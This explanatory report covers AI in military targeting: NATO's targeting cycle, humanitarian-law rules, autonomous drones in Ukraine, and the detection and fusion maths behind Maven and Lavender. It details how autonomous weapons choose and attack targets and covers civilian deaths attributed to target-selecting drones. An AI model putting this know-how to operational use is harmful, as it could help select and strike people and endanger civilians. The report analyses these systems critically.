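# How AI selects targets and combat options, alone and with human decision-makers

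## The targeting process and the rules that govern it

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, with what and when, and assessing the effects afterwards. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. A decision-support system describes, predicts or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Both kinds of system have to fit into a procedure that military staffs already followed, and their use has to comply with laws that diplomats wrote in the 1970s with human attackers in mind.

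That procedure is the targeting cycle, which varies between armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published doctrine from the US Air Force, NATO and Australia into four phases: a commander sets the objectives, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess how well it worked. In real operations, phases run at the same time, and a discovery late in the cycle sends people back to an earlier step.

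NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is a good public guide to who does what. It has six phases where SIPRI has four, mainly because target development, analysis of the means of attack and the commander's decision are separate stages in NATO's version.

### Who does what

Setting objectives starts with political leaders. For a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves the broad sets of targets that commanders may attack. It also sets how much collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property) commanders may accept on their own authority. The joint commander, who leads the land, sea and air forces together, then writes down what the attacks must achieve in measurable terms. Intelligence analysts describe how the parts of the enemy's forces work together. Legal advisers should also join at this stage, and staff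 begin a no-strike list of things that law or policy protects.

Most of the work goes into identifying targets and choosing means. An intelligence analyst opens a file on each candidate target and records what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. The analyst then works out how losing it would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate for the loss. A substation is worth more as a target if it is a radar's only source of power than if the radar has three backups. Intelligence staff at least one level of command higher coordinate a check of the file's accuracy.

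Operations officers lead the next step, validation. They assess whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would be lawful, and whether the sources behind the target file are credible. In NATO, a board chaired by the commander or a delegate decides these questions, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff.

After validation, a target still needs approval before it can be attacked. Targeting officers first make a target nomination, which proposes the person or object for attack. Specialists measure the exact coordinates, match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. This work produces at least one course of action, a complete option that states which forces and weapons to use, against what, when and by what route. The commander then approves a prioritised list of targets, which is a formal order to attack. The legal adviser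 reviews targets throughout and can ask for more intelligence, but only advises the commander, who is responsible for the decision.

The air, land and naval commands are responsible for carrying out attacks. They turn their share of the target list into orders for aircrews, gun batteries or ships, and monitor the target while those units prepare. Approval from a higher command does not excuse its subordinates. NATO expects the people who carry out an attack to rely on the facts they have and on those they should reasonably have obtained.

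In the assessment phase, intelligence analysts estimate the damage to the target, to its function and to the larger system it served. A bridge that loses a span can carry lorries again two days later on a temporary deck, so a photograph of the damage is weak evidence that the bridge is out of use. Operations staff check whether the munition behaved as planned, and certified analysts document the harm to civilians. Staff then recommend another attack or take the target off the list.

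### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which staff know that the target exists, have validated it, and plan the attack over days or longer. Some of these attacks are scheduled for a set time, while others are on call, meaning that the crews have a plan but no set time and wait for someone to locate the target.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during the current period of operations, usually the current 24 hours. The target may already be on a list but not have been selected, or its file may be incomplete. If it is entirely unexpected, staff have to develop, validate and prioritise it on the spot, perhaps diverting aircraft from another task. NATO divides the work into find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Sensors detect a possible target, and staff establish what it is, where it is and how long they have to act.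 While other sensors follow it, officers check the restrictions and the expected civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain final approval.

All the legal checks still apply when time is short, but people do more of the thinking beforehand. For time-sensitive targets, which usually warrant immediate attack, NATO commanders fill in a table in advance that sets out who may approve an attack, how much collateral damage is authorised, and which staff must help identify the target. In NATO's sample table, the head of a single component, such as the air force, may approve an attack on a dangerous surface-to-air missile, but only the joint commander may approve one on a loaded ballistic-missile launcher. An officer with minutes to act therefore applies a judgement that others made with more time but without seeing the situation.

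### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight, whatever their reasons for going to war. Three of its rules apply to every attack, and their main written source is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but customary international law contains the same basic rules.

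Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An air force may bomb an ammunition depot but not the school across the road. According to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), US forces killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, when they bombed a school at Minab in Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Pentagon had issued no official statement four and a half months later.

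Airports, power grids and communications networks serve both soldiers and civilians, and NATO members disagree about how to treat such objects. Under the alliance's text, a hospital that houses an enemy command post keeps its protected status as long as it still treats patients. The United States entered a reservation in 2021, objecting that an army could then shield a headquarters by putting it in a working hospital. It also rejected NATO's presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is making no military contribution, arguing that it may require more certainty than combat allows. This disagreement matters for any tool that outputs a probability, because someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

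Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers must not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule would forbid flattening an occupied block of flats to kill one sniper on the roof, but not attacking an ammunition depot when the only expected civilian harm is broken windows in an empty shop next door. Because the test concerns expectations at the time of the decision, an attack is not disproportionate merely because it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen, and one that kills nobody by luck may still have been unlawful.

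Under the rule on precautions in attack (Article 57), attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and timing that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. A commander who can hit an arms factory equally well at midday or in the evening, after the civilian workers have gone home, should wait for the evening.

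These rules require different kinds of judgement. Distinction is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether a building holds rockets. It also involves legal interpretation, since NATO members differ on when a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities and so loses protection. Precautions involve both fact and value. An engineer can judge whether a smaller bomb would be enough, but how much delay or danger to accept for the sake of the people next door is a question of value. Proportionality depends most on value judgements, because there is no common unit for comparing a family's lives with the destruction of an enemy radar.

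To quantify part of this judgement, NATO staffs use the US method of collateral damage estimation, in which certified analysts model the weapon, the hour of attack and the distance to civilian buildings. NATO says the estimate only assists the commander, who must still decide whether the harm would be excessive, even when the estimate falls within the limit that governments authorised. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that officers who rely too heavily on such models may stop doing the qualitative weighing that the law requires, and that civilian harm may come to seem normal.

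The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with these laws, holds that people may consult software but must make the legal determinations themselves. In its observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report by Arthur Holland Michel, it also says that relying on one system's output alone to decide that an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information.

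### One strike through the cycle

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to stop rocket fire on a river crossing within a week. Drones, satellites and radio intercepts have produced hundreds of hours of material about the enemy's rear area. Analysts or their software sort through it and find lorries calling after dark at a warehouse beside a railway yard. This data processing is part of the identification phase, and it produces a candidate target, a probable rocket store 300 metres from a block of flats. The lorries could also be delivering ordinary goods such as fertiliser, so an analyst looks for a second source and finds an intercepted call about reloading launchers. The board then validates the target.

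Choosing among options comes next, in the same phase. A targeting officer proposes three. The first is a large bomb at noon, when many of the residents are out but forty railwaymen are at work in the yard. The second is two small bombs at three in the morning, which would spare the railwaymen but endanger families asleep in the flats. The third is to cut the road to the warehouse, which would endanger almost nobody but take longer than a week to have any effect. The computer model estimates fewer casualties from the night attack than from the noon one. The legal adviser asks whether the model allows for the rockets themselves exploding. It does not, and including those explosions raises the estimate, though the night attack's expected casualties remain lower. Software could rank the three options, but only after someone had specified how to weigh a day's delay against a life.

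The commander weighs the advantage against the revised figure, decides that the harm would not be excessive, and approves the night attack. Formal approval therefore comes at the end of the second phase, but it is not the last decision. At ten to three a drone shows a passenger train halted in the yard, and the crew suspends the attack until the train has gone. If a launcher had driven out of the warehouse in the meantime, staff would have had to start a dynamic engagement alongside the planned one. The next day, analysts check new images for signs of secondary explosions and count the rockets still landing on the crossing, so the assessment again involves data processing.

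Blanchard and Bruun place current and near-future decision-support systems in these same stages of the cycle, identification, execution and assessment, and regard software that meaningfully helps to set the overall objectives as largely aspirational. A tool that only sorts intelligence can still have a large influence, because the commander sees and chooses from only the candidates that reach the board. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make a related argument in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, based on Israel's reported practice since October 2023, that software that helps to identify, select and nominate targets can constrain human involvement in legally significant decisions.

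### Why software entered this work

Armed forces used computers in targeting for decades before the current AI systems. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula. Armed forces now want AI tools because sensors gather more material than analysts could view, let alone connect, and because they want to act sooner after identifying a target. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that such tools suit almost any repeated decision that draws on large amounts of disparate data. Press reports credit the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform of this kind, with helping to sustain the pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

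## Decision support and autonomous weapons

The Maven Smart System is decision support because a person has to order any attack on the targets it proposes. An autonomous weapon needs no approval between identifying a target and applying force. The distinction does not depend on how advanced the software is. Some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons because the victim's step sets them off, even though they contain no AI. A platform that combines satellite images, intercepted calls and radar tracks is still decision support if a person decides on each attack.

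### Two routes to a use of force

Blanchard and Bruun sort the functions of decision support into describing, predicting and recommending. In the case of the suspected rocket store, software describes when it flags every lorry at the warehouse in a week of drone footage. It predicts when it forecasts the next delivery for about two in the morning, and it recommends when it nominates the warehouse as a target or ranks the night attack above the one at noon. One product may do all three or only some of them.

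Unlike decision support, an autonomous weapon works only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, where it carries out a decision that people made earlier and in general terms. For example, a commander decides to destroy the air-defence radars in a certain valley, and the weapon selects which radar to strike and when. Armed forces want such weapons for their reach, endurance and speed, especially where a radio link would fail.

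Autonomous weapons and decision support systems also cause harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon wrongly labels a bus as a missile launcher, it attacks the bus unless something stops it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a person believes the label and acts on it. Safety measures for the weapon are limits set before launch and some means of overriding it afterwards, while the safety of decision support depends heavily on whether users can question and reject its outputs. Decision support is not necessarily safer, because a single flawed model can give many officers false target nominations at once, and the faster they work, the less time they have to find the flaw.

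The user of an autonomous weapon applies the rules of distinction and proportionality before activating it, and those judgements may no longer hold when the weapon strikes, for instance because a market has opened in the search area. The user of decision support can judge at the time of the attack but bases that judgement partly on the software's summary of the facts, so lawyers ask how far the user may rely on it.

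Regulators have concentrated on autonomous weapons rather than decision support. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision support, even though such software shapes the choice before any person considers it. Governments extended the Geneva talks for two years in November 2026, according to Anews, and those talks also concern weapons that select and engage targets themselves.

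### How a weapon engages a target alone

When an artillery unit sends a small winged drone with a camera and an explosive charge to find enemy self-propelled guns, people make most of their decisions before launch. Engineers supply the target profile, the features by which the weapon recognises what it may attack. In an anti-radar weapon, the profile can be a set of radio signals. In a drone with image recognition, it is a pattern that the software has extracted from training pictures, which nobody can write out as a definition and check line by line. Planners draw the search area and set a time limit. The crew then activate and launch the weapon, leaving the remaining choices to it.

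The drone flies to the area, and its computer examines the camera images as they arrive. When something resembles the profile, the software gives it a confidence score, say between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold people set in advance. If the threshold is 0.8, a gun in the open that scores 0.93 is a match, but the same gun scoring 0.6 under a camouflage net is not. A timber lorry with a long load might score 0.82, and the drone would then attack it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would prevent that attack, but the drone would miss more guns. Designers can require a match to persist over many frames, or require heat-sensor data to match the camera images. These checks remove errors caused by glare or one bad angle, but a lorry with a warm engine passes both if it looks like a gun throughout.

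Several objects may match a drone's target profile. If the drone attacks the first match it finds, its flight path determines which vehicle it destroys. A drone that completes its sweep before attacking can choose the match with the highest score.

Once the software has selected an object, it keeps the camera on it, steers the dive and detonates the charge. The drone can be programmed to abort the attack if the object's score falls as the drone gets closer, the object leaves the search area or the battery runs low. It then resumes its search, flies back or crashes at a spot the crew chose beforehand. An operator with a working radio link can also call off the attack. Without a link, the drone aborts only under the programmed conditions, so if a school bus pulls up beside the gun, the attack continues unless the software can recognise a bus and its designers made that a reason to stop.

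No step in this sequence establishes that the target is lawful. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that such software compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. A gun has much the same outline whether its crew are firing or surrendering. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from June 2026, warns that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, which people control before launch.

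### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's role in a weapon's control loop. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russian long-range weapons conducted with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the system may find and track objects, but an operator makes the final decision to attack. With a human on the loop, the system can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system attacks without human intervention.

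These labels describe only the last moment before an attack. They leave out who chose the target profile, area and time, and what the person could know or do then. An operator who has eight seconds to stop each of forty engagements is on the loop, and so is one who watches a single drone for twenty minutes. Planners who study a lone warship for two days and then launch a missile that nobody can recall are out of the loop when it strikes, but they may have decided far more than an officer in the loop who clicks through a list of targets.

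Press coverage has the same problem. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russian operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station. Software apparently chose the object to hit once the drone got there. The title of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), however, suggests that the same drone did everything itself.

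### Four hard cases

The US Patriot air-defence system detects and selects targets. In manual mode, an operator fires at them, and the Patriot works as decision support. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself, and it works as an autonomous weapon with its crew on the loop. The launcher and missiles are the same in both modes, so inspecting a parked launcher would not show which kind of system it would be in the next battle. Blanchard and Bruun take the two modes as evidence that the category depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command as well as the machine.

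A drone pilot may mark a lorry on the screen and then lose the radio link to jamming, leaving software to fly the last stretch. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, discuss such guidance among the most constrained AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but concede that many of these drones are not properly autonomous. Under the definition, a drone is not autonomous as long as its software keeps tracking the lorry that the pilot marked. The pilot selected the target and only lost the ability to change course or call off the attack, as happens with many guided missiles. But if smoke hides the lorry for two seconds and the software then locks on to a different one, it has selected a target that nobody chose. Whether the drone counts as autonomous can therefore depend on whether its designers made it give up or look for a similar target after losing sight of the first.

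Loitering munitions can circle over an area before they attack. Many have an operator who watches the video and picks the target, so they are not autonomous weapons. A loitering munition that searches an area and attacks what it finds by itself does meet the definition. Wood and colleagues list Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars, among several long-established weapons that select their own targets. Such weapons differ in how much the crew has decided in advance. Few civilian objects emit the signals of an air-defence radar, so a crew that sends an anti-radar weapon over a battlefield can predict fairly well what kind of thing it will hit. A crew that sends a camera drone to find and attack lorries along forty kilometres of road can predict very little. Both weapons are autonomous, and the definition does not take into account how predictable their targets are.

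An officer may receive eighty recommendations in a shift and approve every one unread. Formally this is decision support, since no attack follows without the approval. Blanchard and Bruun call it de facto use of an autonomous weapon, and attribute it to time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The comparison is apt in one respect, because an officer who would approve anything stops no false positives. But a legal adviser or an aircrew may still notice an error, and the officer can start reading the recommendations again. Some of these chances to catch an error disappear when engineers connect the software directly to fire control, as in certain experimental programmes where it points a weapon at the target for the user.

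### Terminal guidance and target selection in Ukraine

Jamming is the main reason for putting autonomy on drones in the war in Ukraine. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. Terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that the pilot has marked, has since become common. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 on Ukraine's short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot and now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned-systems regiment, says that many Ukrainian drones have it. In an interview retold in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, he explains that pilots often lose the signal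 shortly before impact. His example is the Hornet attack drone, whose satellite link can drop out during a steep dive.

On long-range drones, the autonomy starts earlier in the flight. According to the Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), onboard computers find the drone's position without GPS by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images, then take over from manual guidance for the final approach. American Tomahawk cruise missiles matched stored scenes in the 1980s, but the equipment is now smaller and cheaper. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses a unit of about 20 kilograms, AIN notes, while a computer the size of a credit card can now do the job on a cheap drone.

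How often terminal guidance hits is less clear, because many of the favourable statements come from people with something to promote. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones advertises a targeting module as precise under jamming, even against a moving target. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the LITAVR drone identifies its target and guides itself to impact, but neither statement is a test result. An undated Euromaidan Press article quotes a complaint that the technology works poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, says that Russia's fibre-optic control cables proved far more effective than AI targeting. Newer software may be better, but neither side has published hit rates that would settle the question.

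Evidence that software also selects targets comes mainly from the wreckage of Russian drones. The V2U attack drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor on a Chinese circuit board and probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026). Earlier examples had a mobile-phone modem through which a pilot could fly them. In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, reported his third captured V2U without a modem, so nobody could have steered it or called it back. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes from the missing radio parts, the computing power and the drones' behaviour that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone in combat. Beskrestnov has also made the more serious claim that V2Us attacked crowds at a market, but Telegraf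 offers no other evidence for it.

By July 2026 he had found a similar arrangement, with a camera and a computer but no control antenna, on the mass-produced Molniya drone. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports his view that both armies were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat.

The petrol-station attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case. *The New York Times* investigated it, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* relays the findings. The drone hit a wall beside the station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and technicians concluded that its software had been steering it towards propane tanks. The strongest evidence was an unencrypted computer module containing terrain photographs and code. Experts who read the code said that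 developers had trained the system to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. The lack of antennas alone would not prove that the software chose the target, because a drone without a radio can also follow a fixed route. Reporters also saw Nvidia computers inside two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and the company confirmed from a photograph that the device was its product.

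This is good evidence that Russia has sent drones with target-selecting software against Zaporizhzhia. The evidence about the last seconds of this flight is weaker, because it comes largely from Ukrainian specialists who drew their conclusions partly from the wreckage of other drones. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

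There is less public evidence about Ukraine's own use. A June 2026 report claimed that Ukrainian forces had tested drones near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after a switch to "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. Zhluktenko says that all systems now in the field keep people substantially involved, especially in choosing the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard says that both sides already have the capability but do not use it widely. These accounts are compatible if Ukraine has run only a few tests, though people who serve in or work for its forces may also have reasons to say little.

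Opinions differ on how long operators will keep this role. One expert told UNN that they will remain necessary in the short and medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He would have an operator bring the drone to the target area and let it search only there. AIN's study expects Russia to drop the operator's confirmation sooner. It argues that existing hardware and software can already do without it. It also argues that Russia can build so many of these weapons that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter militarily, though this estimate does not consider the people a misdirected drone might kill.

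## How sensor data becomes a list of possible targets

An attack drone that selects its own target may have only one camera, while the Maven Smart System takes in far more data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites her figure and adds that people in the industry say the number has since grown considerably. No team of analysts could review all this data, so software reduces it in several steps, each of which leaves something out.

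### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. By 2019 the drones had gathered over four million hours of it in the Middle East, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. The project first aimed to have computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, do the initial viewing. Thousands of people helped label and organise the training data, and by the end of 2017 intelligence units were using the software against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. Google was an early partner but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, soon became the main industry partner.

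Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from day to day, wanted it to do more than label video. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Manson, who wrote a book about the project, describes how Cukor tried to bypass the intelligence side, where he had once worked, and deliver AI directly to the people who run operations. That effort led to the Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command now uses. "Maven" can therefore mean either the Pentagon programme, which also produces recognition models, or the platform that displays those models' results alongside other data.

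The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

### Collection and conversion

The data include satellite images, drone video, infrared and radar readings, intercepted communications and documents. Each source records only part of what is there. A camera can show the shape of a lorry, but not through thick cloud. Radar works through cloud but gives a coarser picture. An intercepted call may reveal a plan but not the caller's location.

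Gaps in sensor data can be mistaken for real conditions on the ground. In October 2023 the Israeli military tracked more than a million mobile phones to see how many people had left northern Gaza, and officers showed journalists a map of 620 blocks coloured by how much of each block's population had left. Human Rights Watch (2024) objects that phone masts locate a phone only roughly, and that many residents could not charge their phones after Israel cut the power lines. Such a count would miss a family whose phones had run out of charge, and a commander might mistake an occupied block for an empty one.

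Conversion puts the records into a common format. Many sensors use their manufacturer's own data format, so software has to give every record the same basic fields, such as time, coordinates, source and type of object. For a drone image, it calculates the position on the ground from the drone's location and height and the camera's angle. Even a five-second difference between two sensors' clocks will make a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour appear in two places more than 80 metres apart.

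Before Maven, people did much of this by hand, comparing separate screens and printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said they spent 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and 3 per cent analysing it. Converting the data makes the sources comparable and searchable, but loses any information that has no field in the new format. For example, a translator may be unsure whether a caller said "rockets" or "pipes", and that doubt is lost if the form has room for only one word.

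### Fusing several sensors into one track

Fusion combines readings that seem to concern the same object. Suppose a radar places a lorry 4,300 metres along a road, with a typical error of 100 metres, and a drone places one at 4,200 metres, with a typical error of 20 metres. The software first tests whether both readings could be of the same lorry. Given these errors, two readings of the same lorry would typically differ by about 102 metres (the square root of 100² + 20²). These differ by 100 metres, so the software treats them as one object.

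It then averages the two positions, weighting each by one over the square of its error. The drone's reading counts 25 times as much as the radar's, and the fused position is about 4,204 metres, with an error of just under 20 metres. The software uses the lorry's speed and direction to predict where it should be a few seconds later, then matches the next readings to that prediction, building up a series of positions called a track.

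A track lets an analyst follow a vehicle from one sensor's view into another's and see where it was an hour ago. But it no longer shows that the sensors disagreed about the vehicle's position. Two lorries driving 100 metres apart could have produced the same readings, in which case the screen would show one lorry at a point where there was none. The software can also swap two vehicles' tracks. If a lorry carrying rockets and a bread van go under a bridge together and the van comes out first, the software may attach the lorry's history to the van.

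Fusion can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. If two intelligence reports repeat the same informant's claim, software that treats them as independent will assign the claim a higher confidence, even though the second report adds no evidence.

### Detection and classification

Detection finds where an object is in an image, and classification identifies its type. To train a model for both, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and label each object. Software then adjusts the model until its boxes and labels closely match theirs. Given a new image, the model produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Detection and classification often happen before fusion, because the models run on individual video feeds and the platform then combines their detections with other data.

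Automating image review saves analysts a great deal of time. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites.

The model passes on only boxes and labels, so the data leaves out the rest of the scene. If nobody trained it to recognise children, a child beside the lorry gets no box. The model can also use only the labels its developers chose. If those are "lorry" and "launcher", it will either give a mobile crane one of those labels or ignore it. Even a correct label doesn't establish what the object is for. The lorries at the warehouse by the railway yard were lorries, but an analyst still had to find out whether they carried rockets or fertiliser.

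### Thresholds, precision and recall

As on an attack drone, an object counts as a match only if its score reaches a set threshold. Here, the software flags matches for an analyst. Unless the screen also shows the scores, the box around an object that barely reached the threshold looks the same as the box around a near-certain match.

Recall is the share of real targets that the software flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real targets. A detector can have high recall but very low precision if real targets are rare.

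Suppose sensors record 100,000 objects in an area, of which 1,000 are military and 99,000 are civilian. A detector classifies 90 per cent of the military objects and 95 per cent of the civilian ones correctly. It therefore flags 900 military objects, misses 100, and wrongly flags 4,950 civilian ones. Analysts receive 5,850 flags, and only about 15 per cent of them are right, even though the detector classifies most objects of both kinds correctly.

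The general formula is precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of objects that are military, r is recall and f is the share of the other objects that are wrongly flagged. When p is small, precision depends mostly on f. Cutting f from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent leaves 495 false flags against the same 900 correct ones and raises precision to about 65 per cent.

Better training data or a better sensor might achieve that. Raising the threshold also reduces false flags, but it usually lowers recall. If the system found only 700 of the 1,000 military objects at the stricter threshold, precision would be about 59 per cent and it would miss the other 300. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore decide how many missed launchers to accept to avoid wrongly flagging one bus, and engineering alone can't settle that.

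Requiring a second sensor to agree also helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 810 correct flags and about 248 false ones would remain, a precision of 77 per cent. But sensors often make the same mistakes, which makes the gain smaller.

Precision also depends on the location. On a stretch of front line where half the objects are military, the original detector, with its 5 per cent rate of false flags, would have a precision of about 95 per cent, even though most of its flags in the first area would be wrong. In 2024 Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then managed Maven's vision models, said that they "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Without knowing the models' precision and recall and the mix of objects in the test, a commander can learn little from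 that statement about how many flags to distrust.

### What reaches the screen

In the Maven Smart System, yellow boxes mark possible targets on the video or map, and blue boxes mark no-strike zones. Analysts review the labels and confirm or reject them. A user can then compare ways of attacking and order a strike from the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

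According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the platform brings in outside models and hosts separate tools for separate tasks, some more automated than others. The paper stresses that it does not turn raw data into approved targets. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said the platform helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people checked its recommendations.

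Human validation can raise precision a great deal, since an analyst who looks carefully at a yellow box may see that it surrounds a bus. It improves recall much less, because no box draws attention to the 100 military objects that the detector missed. At one minute each, the 5,850 flags in the example would take an analyst more than 97 hours to check, most of them spent on false alarms.

A shared display also spreads its errors to everyone who uses it. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* quotes Rotem Bashi, who commands the Israeli military's Matzpen data unit, on the war with Iran. He calls it a "game changer" that everyone, from headquarters to the pilot, now has the same system with the same data. That removes confusion between units, but if the pilot's map and the headquarters' map come from the same database, the pilot can no longer use one to check the other.

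### Language models in Maven

Maven began with computer vision. Palantir later added large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Claude has powered Maven's language tools so far, although the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over limits on its use.

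Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. At the warehouse, such a tool might report that the same six lorries come every third night. He also said the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An unnamed official at the agency claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but an anonymous estimate is weak evidence for such a precise figure.

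Most public information about the individual tools comes from Palantir. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that list one tool for analysing uploaded files, another for building assistants that can use an organisation's own information, and a third for creating functions without writing code. The documents also describe a library of disclosure rules that helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies. In a 2023 video, Palantir showed an analyst asking an assistant about enemy forces and receiving proposed courses of action, but the scenario was invented and the features were still only planned. A March 2026 company blog post describes an assistant that receives detections from drones and suggests what to do next.

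These documents are good evidence of what Palantir built the tools to do, but they come from the seller and contain little information about how often the answers are right. Particular care is needed when a language model works from detections, because it receives a label such as "launcher" without the picture. If most of the labels are false alarms that nobody has removed, the language model may describe a convincing pattern in the vision model's mistakes.

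### Scoring people by association

If an analyst doubts that software has correctly identified a launcher, they can look at the image again. But membership of an armed group is usually not visible, so software has to infer it from people's contacts and habits. The US National Security Agency tried this with a program called Skynet, which reportedly analysed travel and call records from Pakistan's mobile network and gave high scores to people who behaved like couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that these scores were probably only one part of identifying targets.

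Israel's Lavender is the best-known recent system of this kind. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which cites six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza (copy in the AI Incident Database). The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, but +972 had shared them with it (Fortune, 2024), so its report does not independently confirm the investigation.

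The officers described software that processed surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch believes that the method was "positive unlabeled learning". Developers start with people the military already suspects. Everyone else, including civilians and undiscovered militants, is unlabelled. The algorithm finds characteristics that are more common in the suspected group and gives high scores to other people who share them.

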